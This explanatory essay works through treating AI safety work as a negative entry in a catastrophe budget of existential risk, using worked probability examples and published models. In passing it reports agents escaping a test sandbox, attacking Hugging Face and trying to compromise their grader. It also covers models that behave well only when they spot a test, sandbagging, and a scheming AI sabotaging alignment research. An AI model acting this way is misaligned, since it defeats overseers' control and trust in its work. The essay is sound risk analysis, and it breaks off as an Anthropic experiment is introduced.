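# Counting AI safety work as a reduction in a catastrophe budget

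## What a catastrophe budget is and why some tasks might lower it

A catastrophe budget is a limit on the total probability of catastrophe that a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) may create with a planned set of AI tasks. The developer estimates the risk of each task, adds up the estimates, and drops or changes tasks until the total is within the limit. Nearly every task can only add to the total. Work on AI safety may be an exception, because a better monitoring tool or a repaired security hole makes many later tasks less dangerous. A developer might therefore reasonably want to enter that work as a negative number.

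Nobody has published this scheme as a whole. Its parts come from separate sources, including a proposed legal cap on monthly risk, an economist's model of safety research, a framework for adding up the risks of delegation, and a unit of risk from an internet forum. The terms that connect them, such as "net entry" and "output effect", are new and not established in the literature.

### Misaligned AI and why developers use it

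An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. This can happen because developers train a modern system by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than specifying its goals directly, and then have to infer from its behaviour what it learned. A system that does well in every test may have the intended goals, or it may have learned only to produce whatever scores well. An AI is possibly misaligned when its developers cannot yet tell whether it has unintended goals.

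In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. OpenAI explained that the models were extremely focused on solving the test, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. This falls short of a plan to seize power, but a developer can hardly vouch for a system that breaks into another company to complete a test.

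In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) takes the catastrophe to be an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan assumes the danger grows with capability, because a more capable model is both more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape control.

Developers carry on partly because their rivals do. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 saying that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, The Decoder reports. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", citing the technology's benefits and the danger of authoritarian states getting there first. He wrote in the same post, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, that Anthropic had delayed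 training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to agree on limits they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*.

A more principled reason comes from Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025), who argue that a rational person deciding whether to delegate to an AI system should weigh its misalignment against its accuracy and its reach, meaning the acts available to it. A somewhat misaligned system that knows far more than its user can still be the better choice. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has also argued for using AI labour for safety work. Neither argument establishes how much risk a developer should run in total, which is what a budget is meant to set.

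### Budgeting risk

A catastrophe budget limits how much risk a developer may create. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a concrete version. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment) that each company creates. The government would then hold each company below a threshold, for example 1 percent a month.

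The 1 percent comes from a worked example. The group supposes that AI, at full speed, would take 18 months to get from automating all coding to outdoing top experts at almost everything. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during that time at 75 percent. In the example, regulation lowers that chance to about 40 percent. Spread over 18 months and three companies, that is roughly 1 percent per company per month. The group admits that this threshold is enormously high. The US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

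The risk from a single task is easier to express in microdooms than in percentages. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, so a cap of 1 percent a month is 10,000 microdooms a month. If a company ran a million AI tasks in that month (an illustrative number), each task could add at most a hundredth of a microdoom on average, which is probably too small to measure.

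A forum post from about 2016, *Risk contracts a crackpot idea to save the world*, proposed an early version of the idea, in which people could trade permits for existential risk like permits for carbon emissions. Anyone who wanted to run an experiment that might destroy the world would first have to buy enough of the world's allowance. Commenters objected that the probability of destroying the world, unlike carbon, is not easy to measure. The post's writer replied that a reliable upper bound would be enough. That seems fair for a rocket component but much harder to believe for an AI system with unknown goals.

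A commenter also pointed out that probabilities do not simply add. The one-in-six risks from seven rounds of Russian roulette sum to more than 1, but the true chance of dying is about 72 percent. The error is negligible for very small risks. For large ones, Gan uses the standard fix of adding hazards instead. A hazard is the chance of catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet. If the hazards over a period sum to H, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent.

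### Execution hazard, output effect and net entry

A task is any piece of work that a developer delegates to an AI system, such as fixing a bug or designing an experiment. Its execution hazard is the probability that running it causes a catastrophe, whether or not anyone uses the result. For example, an agent with access to a company's servers could do damage while writing a report that nobody reads. The task's output effect is how much using the result raises or lowers the risk of later tasks.

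An ordinary task adds risk and does not lower the risk of later tasks. A safety task is one the developer delegates to make later AI use safer, so its output effect should be negative. A task's net entry is the total risk with the task in the plan minus the total risk without it.

Suppose a plan contains ten ordinary tasks at 20 microdooms each, which uses all of a 200-microdoom budget. The developer adds a safety task with an execution hazard of 30 microdooms, and its output lowers each of the ten tasks from 20 to 15. The output effect is −50, so the net entry is −20 and the plan now carries 180 microdooms. If the developer uses the spare 20 for another risky task, the negative entry becomes an offset. A stricter rule would limit gross risk, the sum of the execution hazards with no credit for reductions. Under that rule, the plan exceeds the budget even before the extra task is added, because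 its gross risk is 230.

Now suppose the safety task's output is subtly wrong and raises the risk of each later task from 20 microdooms to 22. The net entry becomes +50. Sign uncertainty means not knowing which of these two cases applies.

Gan's model includes something close to a negative budget entry for a whole industry. In a scenario that uses the AI Futures Project's numbers, capability research stops for 12 months while safety research continues. Running existing models for the extra year adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard. The findings from that year's research cut all later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 percent. Each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

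This is less impressive than it sounds, because Gan chose the 8.3 percent so that the answer would be 40, the AI Futures Project's own guess. Gan is open about this and says that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. In an essay quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei expressed the same hope without the numbers, writing that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

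The AI Futures Project concedes that its cap would push companies to keep near-term risk low and might not reward long-run safety research enough. Under a plain cap, a safety task uses up some of the risk allowance like any other task. Crediting the task for its later benefits would remove that penalty, but only if someone could estimate those benefits.

### Gooen's sum of delegation risks

The nearest thing to a ledger for single tasks is Delegation Risk, a website by Ozzie Gooen, a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. For each delegate, Gooen lists the ways in which it could do harm, multiplies the probability of each by the damage, and adds up the products:

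Delegation risk = Σ P(harm) × damage(harm)

Gooen counts harm in dollars. A catastrophe budget includes only one harm, the catastrophe, so the damage is the same in every row and the total is just the sum of the probabilities.

The site's main example is an AI research assistant with a budget of $2,000 a month. A summarising component carries $150 of risk, a component that deploys code $1,100, and a coordinator $520, for a total of $1,770. Gooen then adds a verifier that catches 99 percent of malicious code, which cuts the risk from malicious code from $100 to $1. Delegation Risk gives the new total as $671, which looks like a mistake. That cut alone leaves $1,671, and reaching $671 would also require removing the $1,000 of risk from merely buggy code. Gooen warns in Delegation Risk's *About This Site* that the formulas and numbers are "illustrative, not validated".

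The verifier's line is never negative in either total. Its benefit appears as a smaller number in the deployer's row. The rest of the framework follows the same pattern. Delegation Risk's *Glossary* distinguishes exposure before controls from exposure after them, but has no term for a task that lowers the risk of other tasks. Delegation Risk's *Delegation Accounting* lists benefits on a separate line as money receivable, and exposures are only subtracted from that amount.

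The Delegation Risk site does subtract some safeguards from an existing figure. On its accounting page, an office camera lowers an insurance premium by 20 percent, and in *A Walk-Through*, a courier who completes a certification course lowers the risk score for each delivery by $1.50. The course is effectively a safety task, and its value depends on how many deliveries follow, but the firm's daily risk budget never includes it as an item.

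Gooen records a risk reduction in the row of the task that became safer, which makes it harder to count the same reduction twice. But this leaves out the risk of producing the safeguard. A developer who has to ask a possibly misaligned AI to build the verifier needs to compare that risk with the reduction.

### An estimate of 49 microdooms

One forum writer has tried to express safety work in microdooms, though for human researchers. The writer assumes that 350 people work on AI safety now, that the ideal number is 100,000, that going from nobody to the ideal would remove 20 percentage points of existential risk, and that returns diminish logarithmically. On these assumptions, one additional career averts 49 microdooms. Going from 350 people to 351 covers about 0.025 percent of the logarithmic distance from 1 to 100,000, and 0.025 percent of 20 percentage points is about 50 in a million.

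The writer calls the models extremely naive and says they assume an existential risk from AI above 20 percent. Two other models in the same post show how much the results depend on the assumptions. One has the field growing linearly to 10,000 people and removing 10 percentage points of risk, which gives 10 microdooms per career. The other credits the present 350 people with removing 10 percentage points, which gives an average of 286 microdooms per person.

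I would be wrong to carry any of these figures over to an AI task.

The three models describe whole careers, and a person working at a desk has almost no execution hazard. The writer also starts from a total reduction and divides it among people, so the models assume that no researcher can make things worse.

### Four kinds of safety task

The work that a developer might enter as a negative number falls into four kinds.

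- Alignment research tries to give AI systems the goals that their developers intend. A developer might have an AI run experiments on whether a change in training makes the next model less likely to deceive its users.
- Control and monitoring work tries to prevent serious harm even if a system's goals are wrong. The AI Futures Project mentions AI that watches for rogue agents.
- Security work protects models, code and computers from theft and intrusion, including intrusion by the developer's own AI. The agents in the Hugging Face incident got out through a previously unknown flaw in a piece of server software, The Decoder reports. An AI that found the flaw beforehand, so that engineers could repair it, would have been doing security work.
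- Risk evaluation estimates how dangerous a system is. The AI Futures Project suggests automated auditors that review a company's AI research for signs that it trained a model to underperform on capability tests. An evaluation lowers risk only if somebody acts on the result.

Tasks are on this list because of their purpose, and their effects may differ. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capability work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also allows for safety research that speeds up capabilities, but notes that safety knowledge gained early protects more of what follows.

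Whether safety work belongs in a catastrophe budget as a negative number therefore depends on three questions. How large is a given safety task's net entry? Is that entry still negative once the developer counts the risk of running the task and the chance that its output does harm? If so, should it count as an offset under a risk limit, and should the developer do the safety tasks first?

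## How to calculate the net entry of a safety task

The microdoom examples so far added and subtracted risks. This works because the numbers are tiny, but it becomes inaccurate for larger risks. Safety tasks are harder to count even when the numbers are tiny, because their value comes from changing the risk of other tasks. It helps to calculate the chance of survival first, then derive the risk from it.

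### From single hazards to total risk

A catastrophe ends the plan. The developer reaches task B only if task A went without one, so the chance of getting through both is the chance of getting through A times the chance of then getting through B. For a plan of n tasks with execution hazards h₁ to hₙ:

Total risk = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

If two ordinary tasks, A and B, have hazards of 2 percent and 4 percent, the chance of completing both without a catastrophe is 0.98 × 0.96 = 0.9408, so the total risk is 5.92 percent. Adding the hazards gives a slightly higher figure, 6 percent, because the sum double-counts the cases in which both tasks would have caused a catastrophe. (The numbers for the lettered tasks in this section are illustrative, and much larger than a developer should accept for a single task.)

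Each hazard in the formula has to be conditional, so B's hazard is the probability that B causes a catastrophe given that A did not. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) derives a product of this kind for AI agents that work in several steps. That product has the same requirement, so error rates measured separately for each step are not enough.

The condition matters for a possibly misaligned AI because all its tasks share one source of danger. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the system is misaligned, and that a misaligned system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in A and a 40 percent chance in B, while an aligned one has none. Taken alone, the tasks have hazards of 2 and 4 percent, but the total risk is 10 percent of (1 − 0.8 × 0.6), or 5.2 percent. Getting through A without a catastrophe is some evidence that the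 system is aligned, which lowers the conditional hazard of B to about 3.3 percent. A developer who multiplies the stand-alone survival probabilities will therefore overstate the total risk. This mistake is cautious for ordinary tasks, but it gives safety tasks too much credit, because their credit increases with the estimated risk that comes after them.

A developer who wants only a safe upper limit can add the hazards anyway, since the true total never exceeds their sum. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) uses this fact to build a budget for branching teams of AI agents. Each approved action gets a probability allowance, and the sum of the allowances may not exceed the limit. Agents inside a sandbox (a closed test environment) get no allowance, on the assumption that the sandbox holds.

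The developer can also make the risks add exactly by entering −ln(1 − h) for each task instead of h, because logarithms turn products into sums. A becomes 0.0202 and B becomes 0.0408. Their sum, 0.0610, converts back to 5.92 percent. Gan's model and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) both use this unit for cumulative hazards.

### One safety task in four places

We now add a safety task S. It has an execution hazard of 1 percent, and its output multiplies the hazards of all later tasks by 0.6. If S comes first, A's hazard falls from 2 to 1.2 percent and B's from 4 to 2.4 percent. If S comes last, A's and B's hazards don't change.

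| Order | Chance of getting through | Total risk | Net entry of S (percentage points) | Hazard below which S pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B (no S) | 0.98 × 0.96 | 5.92% | – | – |
| S, A, B | 0.99 × 0.988 × 0.976 | 4.54% | −1.38 | 2.44% |
| A, S, B | 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.976 | 5.31% | −0.61 | 1.64% |
| B, S, A | 0.96 × 0.99 × 0.988 | 6.10% | +0.18 | 0.81% |
| A, B, S | 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.99 | 6.86% | +0.94 | 0% |

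S has the same hazard and the same output in every row, yet its net entry ranges from −1.38 to +0.94. A task's net entry therefore depends on its place in a plan, and a developer cannot look it up for the task in isolation.

Without S, the order of A and B makes no difference, because multiplication gives the same product in either order. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the same point about whole technologies. If developing each technology is a separate gamble with a fixed risk, developing them sooner doesn't change the probability of catastrophe. Order matters when a task changes the hazards of other tasks. If there are several such tasks, finding the best order requires a further rule.

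The entry also depends on what the developer does afterwards. If the developer runs S first and then cancels B, the total risk is 2.19 percent, compared with 2 percent for A alone. The entry for S changes from −1.38 to +0.19 percentage points, although S itself is the same. Adding more dangerous tasks to the plan makes the entry more negative. The arithmetic is right, but it is odd for a budget to give S the most credit in the most reckless plan.

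### The break-even hazard

How dangerous can a safety task be and still pay for itself? Let h be its execution hazard. Let H be the probability of a catastrophe in everything that comes after it, if the developer skips it. Let r be the proportion of H that its output removes. (H is a probability here, whereas in the formula 1 − e^(−H) it stood for a sum of hazards.)

Without the safety task, the chance of getting through the rest of the plan is 1 − H. With it, the developer must first survive the task and then face the smaller risk, so the chance is (1 − h)(1 − H + rH). The task pays if the second number is larger than the first:

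(1 − h)(1 − H + rH) > 1 − H

which rearranges to

h < rH / (1 − H + rH)

Anything that happened before the safety task multiplies both sides equally and drops out.

If S comes first, the combined hazard H of the tasks after it is 5.92 percent. S cuts each task's hazard by 40 percent, but it cuts H by slightly less, 39.7 percent, because smaller hazards overlap less. The reduction rH is therefore 2.35 percentage points, and dividing it by 0.964 gives a limit of 2.44 percent on S's own hazard. S's hazard is 1 percent, well below the limit, so doing S first lowers the total risk. If S comes between B and A, the limit is 0.81 percent, so doing S raises the total risk.

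When the risks are small, the denominator is close to 1, so the limit is about rH. The safety task in the earlier microdoom example removed a quarter of 200 microdooms, so its own hazard could have been as high as 50 microdooms, and it was actually 30.

The denominator changes the result substantially when the risk is high. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research during a pause cuts the later risk by 36 percentage points, from 75 to 39 percent, but the formula gives a break-even hazard of 59 percent for that year. It is higher than the reduction because a catastrophe during the pause would eliminate only the developer's existing chance of success, which was one in four at a 75 percent risk.

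The pause in fact adds less than 2 percent risk for Gan's developer, which leaves a large margin. Most of that margin comes from assuming that the danger arrives late. At full speed, the monthly hazard in Gan's model starts at 0.0047 and rises to 1.20 by the end of development. A month at that final rate would carry about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* likewise puts three quarters of the hazard in the last three months. In such a model, research that uses an early, weak system adds little risk, and nearly all the danger it could reduce is still ahead. If early systems were already dangerous, the margin would shrink because the research would add more risk and less of the total danger would remain to be reduced.

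The formula treats h and r as separate numbers, but a more ambitious safety task may well raise both. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes this tradeoff for an AI that only predicts text. Asking it for more help reduces "timeout risk", the risk that a cautious developer achieves too little before somebody else causes a catastrophe. However, a human is unlikely to have written a complete plan for solving AI risk, so a model asked to predict one may predict the output of a manipulative superintelligence instead. The paper concludes that asking outright for such a plan is probably not worth the risk.

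The break-even test is a weak standard. Suppose a bolder version of S removes 60 percent of each later hazard instead of 40, but has an execution hazard of 3 percent. Its limit in first place is 3.6 percent, so it passes, but its net entry is only −0.60, less than half the credit of the modest version. The test only compares a safety task with doing nothing, so the developer should also compare it with a smaller request.

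The philosopher Thorstad (2023) gives two cautions about r in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. The first is to distinguish relative from absolute reductions. A relative reduction of 20 percent takes a risk from 10 to 8 percent, while an absolute reduction of 20 percentage points takes a risk from 30 to 10 percent. The r in the formula is relative, so the claim "this tool cuts risk by 20 percent" can't be used in a budget until someone specifies which kind of reduction is meant.

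Thorstad also cautions that background risk makes any single reduction worth less. In one set of estimates for a biosecurity programme, adding a background risk of 20 percent per century raises the cost of a year of life saved from $18–50 to $7,100–20,000. Background risk has a smaller effect on a net entry. With a fixed 20 percent chance of some unrelated catastrophe, the net entry for S in first place is −1.11 percentage points instead of −1.38, but the sign and the break-even hazard stay the same. This no longer holds if the safety task takes long enough for the background risk to grow while it runs.

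### Why entries cannot simply be summed

Suppose the developer has a second safety task, T, with the same hazard and the same effect as S. Each removes 40 percent of later risk. Together they leave 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of it, so they remove 64 percent rather than 80. If the developer runs S, then T, then A and B, the total risk is 3.71 percent. T lowers the total by 0.83 percentage points, compared with 1.38 if the developer had run T without S.

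Even that is a favorable estimate for T, because it assumes that the output of S also makes T safer to run. If S protects only the ordinary tasks, the entry for T is −0.44, and the entry for a third task of the same kind would be +0.13, because the first two have left too little risk to justify another 1 percent hazard. If no later risk remained, every further safety task would only add risk.

The 64 percent figure assumes that T removes 40 percent of the risk S leaves. Together, the tasks remove only 40 percent of the risk if they repair the same security holes, but 80 percent if they deal with entirely separate parts of it. Some tasks reduce risk only when done together, such as an evaluation that detects a dangerous system and a procedure for shutting down a system that fails it. A developer who estimates each task alone will miss how the tasks affect each other's value.

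Epidemiologists have the same problem when they divide responsibility for a disease among several causes. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* cites figures for chronic cough that attribute 41.2 percent of cases to smoking, and 51.2 percent to smoking and workplace dust together. Dust's share is the remaining 10 percent if smoking is counted first, but can be different if dust is counted first. *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors* describes one remedy, which is to calculate each cause's share in every possible order and take the average. The averages add up to the correct total.

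The same method would give S and T 32 percentage points each out of the 64. That seems a fair way to share credit between two research teams, but it is a poor guide to whether the developer should run T. Once S is done, T will remove 24 points of the original risk. The average of 32 includes the case where T is done before S, which can no longer happen.

Intuition doesn't help much with these calculations. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked people to divide $100 million among projects against three independent catastrophes to maximise the chance of surviving all three. Because the survival chances multiply, it is better to favour the risk that humanity is least likely to survive, other things being equal. For instance, raising one survival chance from 4% to 9% is better than raising another from 40% to 80%, since 9% × 40% is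 3.6% and 4% × 80% is only 3.2%. The 783 participants in the first experiment spread the money too evenly and gave too little weight to how bad each risk was to begin with.

Elga has since agreed, in a forum discussion of the paper, that the effect is modest when every risk is small. With survival chances of 80 and 99 percent, an equal improvement is worth about 24 percent more on the first risk than on the second. At the scale of microdooms, both this difference and the error from adding hazards become negligible, but the overlap between S and T remains. Two tasks that each remove 40 percent of later risk together remove 64 percent of it, not 80, whether that risk is 6 percent or 6 microdooms, so adding their separate entries gives the wrong total in any unit.

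### Published models of risk now against risk later

Several writers have modelled the same tradeoff for humanity as a whole. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Nick Bostrom's distinction between step risks and state risks. A step risk comes from a single event, such as switching on the first superintelligent AI, while a state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays vulnerable to something like nuclear war or an asteroid. Alignment research takes the place of S, and waiting for its results adds state risk.

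McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. The state risk, based on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage, is about 0.003 percent a year. A year's delay therefore removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds. McAleese calls the guesses very uncertain, but a delay would still reduce risk on balance if research were a hundred times less productive.

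Other dangerous technologies complicate the result. McAleese puts their combined step risk this century at about 8 percent, mainly from engineered pandemics and unforeseen inventions, compared with Ord's 10 percent for AI. An aligned superintelligence could guard against these risks, which is a reason to build it first. The main problem with this "reordering" is that it leaves less time for alignment research, and McAleese does not settle which effect is larger. Spread evenly over the century, the 8 percent would add only 0.08 percentage points a year, far less than the assumed gain from a year of research. That favours waiting, though step risks by definition do not arrive evenly.

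Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their basic model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology. If technology eventually becomes safe, faster progress shortens the time spent at dangerous levels and so lowers the total hazard, even if the risk rises at first. In another case they give, safety improves over time independently of technology, and speeding up technology can raise the total hazard without limit and make a catastrophe certain.

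In McAleese's model, safety comes from years of research, which delay allows more time for, whereas in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's it comes with technological progress and, in a fuller version, with the wealth that lets people pay for it. Neither model fits safety work by AI well, because that work needs both capable systems and time to use them.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, recommends much shorter delays than McAleese because he takes the point of view of people alive now, whom a superintelligence might save from disease and ageing. They have about 40 years left on average, so each year of waiting carries roughly a 2.5 percent chance of death, about 800 times McAleese's state risk. If the risk from superintelligence falls by a tenth each year, the best delay in his basic model is about eight months for an initial risk of 20 percent and 9.4 years for an initial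 risk of 50 percent.

The eight-month wait balances a higher chance of success against the deaths that occur during the delay. Waiting a year would raise the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent, a proportional gain of 2.5 percent, which is about equal to the loss from deaths during that year. A catastrophe budget doesn't count those deaths, so a developer should not use Bostrom's waiting times for it. Bostrom says he has left the aim of minimising existential risk for later work.

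These three models don't cover whether a particular AI system should do the work. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann et al., 2025) addresses that question. It assumes that the human and the AI each maximise expected utility, and that the human is uncertain about the AI's beliefs, its values and the actions available to it. Handing over every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment. Even if their values are identical, the human has to trust the AI's estimates completely. This means that if the human learns that the AI expects any quantity to be at least t, the human must then expect it to be at least t too.

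Handing over a particular kind of decision requires much less. The human compares two scores, one for the problems the human would face alone and one for the problems the AI would face. Each score is the expected losses from wrong choices minus the expected gains from right ones.

In one example, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Bob knows one of the values that is not in the box, but he gets a private bonus of 4 or penalty of 3 for opening it. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should decide for herself, though the margin is thin. She gets 2 on average if she always opens the box and about 1.92 if she leaves the choice to Bob.

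In another example, Alice and Bob have the same values and beliefs, but Bob has access to two extra boxes that both pay well. Alice does much better by delegating to Bob, and would still do better if he charged a small fee. A third example, in which Bob is risk-averse and charges $50, is less convincing. Herrmann and colleagues say Alice should hire him, but his choices earn her only about $23 on average before the fee.

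The example with the extra boxes comes closest to a safety task. A developer would delegate S mainly because its output leads to a better set of later problems, in which A and B are less dangerous. But the model covers only a single decision to delegate, and Herrmann and colleagues leave sequences of decisions to future work. Their scores also average gains against losses, so a large enough benefit can justify any probability of catastrophe, which a catastrophe budget is meant to prevent.

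## How safety work done by AI could make later AI safer

A safety task lowers risk only if somebody uses what it produces. If an AI writes an excellent monitoring tool that never runs, the task removes none of the later risk, and r in the break-even formula is zero. Several things have to happen before the output lowers risk, and they depend on the kind of work.

### Five routes to lower risk

Better training makes the next model less likely to have unintended goals. This may be the most valuable route, since a model with the right goals is safer in every task it does. But AI researchers mostly test training methods on small models, so a method also has to work on a large one. The developer then has to adopt it, and its effect has to last through later training.

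Better detection shortens the time a misaligned model stays in use and so lowers the hazard of the tasks it would have done next, though it doesn't change the model's goals. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* bases a strategy on detection, since a developer who can't solve alignment may still be able to catch misaligned models and fix them. Detection helps only if someone investigates the alarm, withdraws the model and corrects the cause.

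Detection may also get harder as models improve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Notes* that researchers compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during it. A budget that counts the same risk reduction from today's detection tool for every future generation of models therefore probably overestimates the tool's benefit.

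Better security lowers the chance that a misaligned model escapes or somebody steals it. AI systems can already find serious software flaws. In October 2026, a group used ChatGPT to build a complete attack on the Chrome browser in six days and claimed a $250,000 bounty, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #190*. After AI finds a flaw, engineers still have to repair it and users have to install the repair before an attacker finds the same flaw.

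A better risk estimate helps only when it leads a developer to cancel, delay or restrict something dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That finding lowers risk if crossing the threshold triggers a precaution that Anthropic would otherwise have skipped.

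The last route is to make the wider world harder to attack, which lowers the chance that an escaped AI can do catastrophic harm. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith suggests using AI to watch for rogue AI activity, spot attempts at manipulation, and speed up vaccines and disease surveillance. IFP, a US think tank, recommends public investment in cybersecurity and biosecurity. This route is probably the slowest, because software companies, hospitals and governments all have to act on the results. It also protects against other developers' AI, a benefit that one developer's budget leaves out.

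### Carlsmith's security factors and feedback loops

Carlsmith groups this work under three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step in AI development would be. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back when a step is too dangerous.

In an earlier essay, Carlsmith describes each developer as having a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation locates its edge, and restraint keeps the frontier from crossing it. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime, where the explorer needs a heat lamp to melt the slime, a flashlight to see it, and the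 ability to stand still until the way is clear.

AI labour can drive two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, more capable AI speeds up capabilities research. In the safety loop, safe access to capable AI strengthens the security factors, which gives developers safe access to still more capable AI. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to outpace the capabilities loop or to restrain it. If only capabilities research benefits from AI labour, he expects developers will soon build systems they can't control, unless they hold back a great deal or the problem turns out to be easy.

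AI is already speeding up the development of more capable AI at Anthropic. Its models' benchmark scores have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

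There is much less evidence on the speed of the safety loop. In a forum post, *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a researcher who studies the internals of AI models estimated that better tools around existing AI could make the team's work three to five times as fast. Two months later, the team had moved from toy models to real ones, where experiments took longer and results were harder to interpret. The researcher estimated that this new work could be 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

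In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that its categories describe the debate about AI safety better than they describe AI. He adds that the frontier and the safety range are far from independent, and that humanity's survival depends on every developer's frontier and range. Carlsmith accepts that the picture leaves a lot out, but defends it as a trade-off between simplicity and subtlety. Wentworth's point about independence matters for a budget because a task that extends the safety range may also advance the frontier.

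### The minimum viable alignment researcher

In March 2022, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed in *Musings on the Alignment Problem* that developers aim for a "minimal viable product" for alignment. In business, the term means the simplest version of a product that is still useful. Leike meant an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems.

An AI system that does safety research would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. It would not have to be fully aligned either. It could do useful research without access to the open internet and without telling its users everything it knows. Leike's plan assumes that judging an idea is easier than having one, which is doubtful for some kinds of safety research.

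Carlsmith adopts the idea but sets a stricter standard, under which the AI must safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. An AI that is good only at running experiments might meet Leike's standard but would not meet Carlsmith's.

Leike's main worry was that a similar system might speed up AI progress more than alignment, since the daily work in both fields is much alike. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum copy of the proposal, identified two further key questions. One is whether an AI can be that good at research without having goals of its own. The other is whether somebody will build a system that needs new alignment ideas before the AI researcher has had time to produce them.

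### How credit compounds and where the chain breaks

Leike's proposal implies that each generation of AI helps to secure the next. Suppose a developer plans five generations, and each carries a 4 percent chance of catastrophe. (These numbers are illustrative, and they leave out the hazard of the safety work itself.) The total risk is 18.5 percent. If the first generation does safety work that cuts the hazard of each of the four later ones by a fifth, the total falls to 15.7 percent. If every generation does the same for its successors, the total falls to 12.8 percent.

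The credit for the first round of work depends on whether the later rounds needed it. Suppose each round is possible only because the previous one made the AI trustworthy enough to do it. Without the first round, the total would go back up to 18.5 percent, so the first round gets credit for 5.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 on its own. The developer must not also credit the later rounds with the same reduction.

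A longer chain of handovers is more likely to fail at some point. If each of the four handovers has an 80 percent chance of working, and one failure ends all further improvement, there is only a 41 percent chance that all four work. The expected total risk is then 14.6 percent, and the credit for the first round falls to 3.9 points.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that more capable models are no more dangerous. If each generation would otherwise be 25 percent more dangerous than the one before, safety work that removed a fifth of the hazard each time would only cancel the increase, and the hazard would stay at 4 percent.

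*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways that using AI to align the next model could fail. The AI and the people working with it may not find a way to do it. A scheming AI, one that secretly pursues its own goals, may sabotage the research. Or the research may look convincing but contain serious, unnoticed errors. A developer who knows that the research has failed can still stop. Sabotage and unnoticed errors are worse because the developer may go ahead, believing that the next model is safe.

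*ReSI* (2026) describes a loop in which AI repeatedly improves a model's safety. As a safeguard, each update has to pass a fixed test before the loop continues. A fixed test can stop an update that makes a measured behaviour worse, but it can't detect a problem that it doesn't measure.

### The experiment with 97 percent against 23 percent

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on whether AI agents could do alignment research by themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarizes the experiment, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the details. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are.

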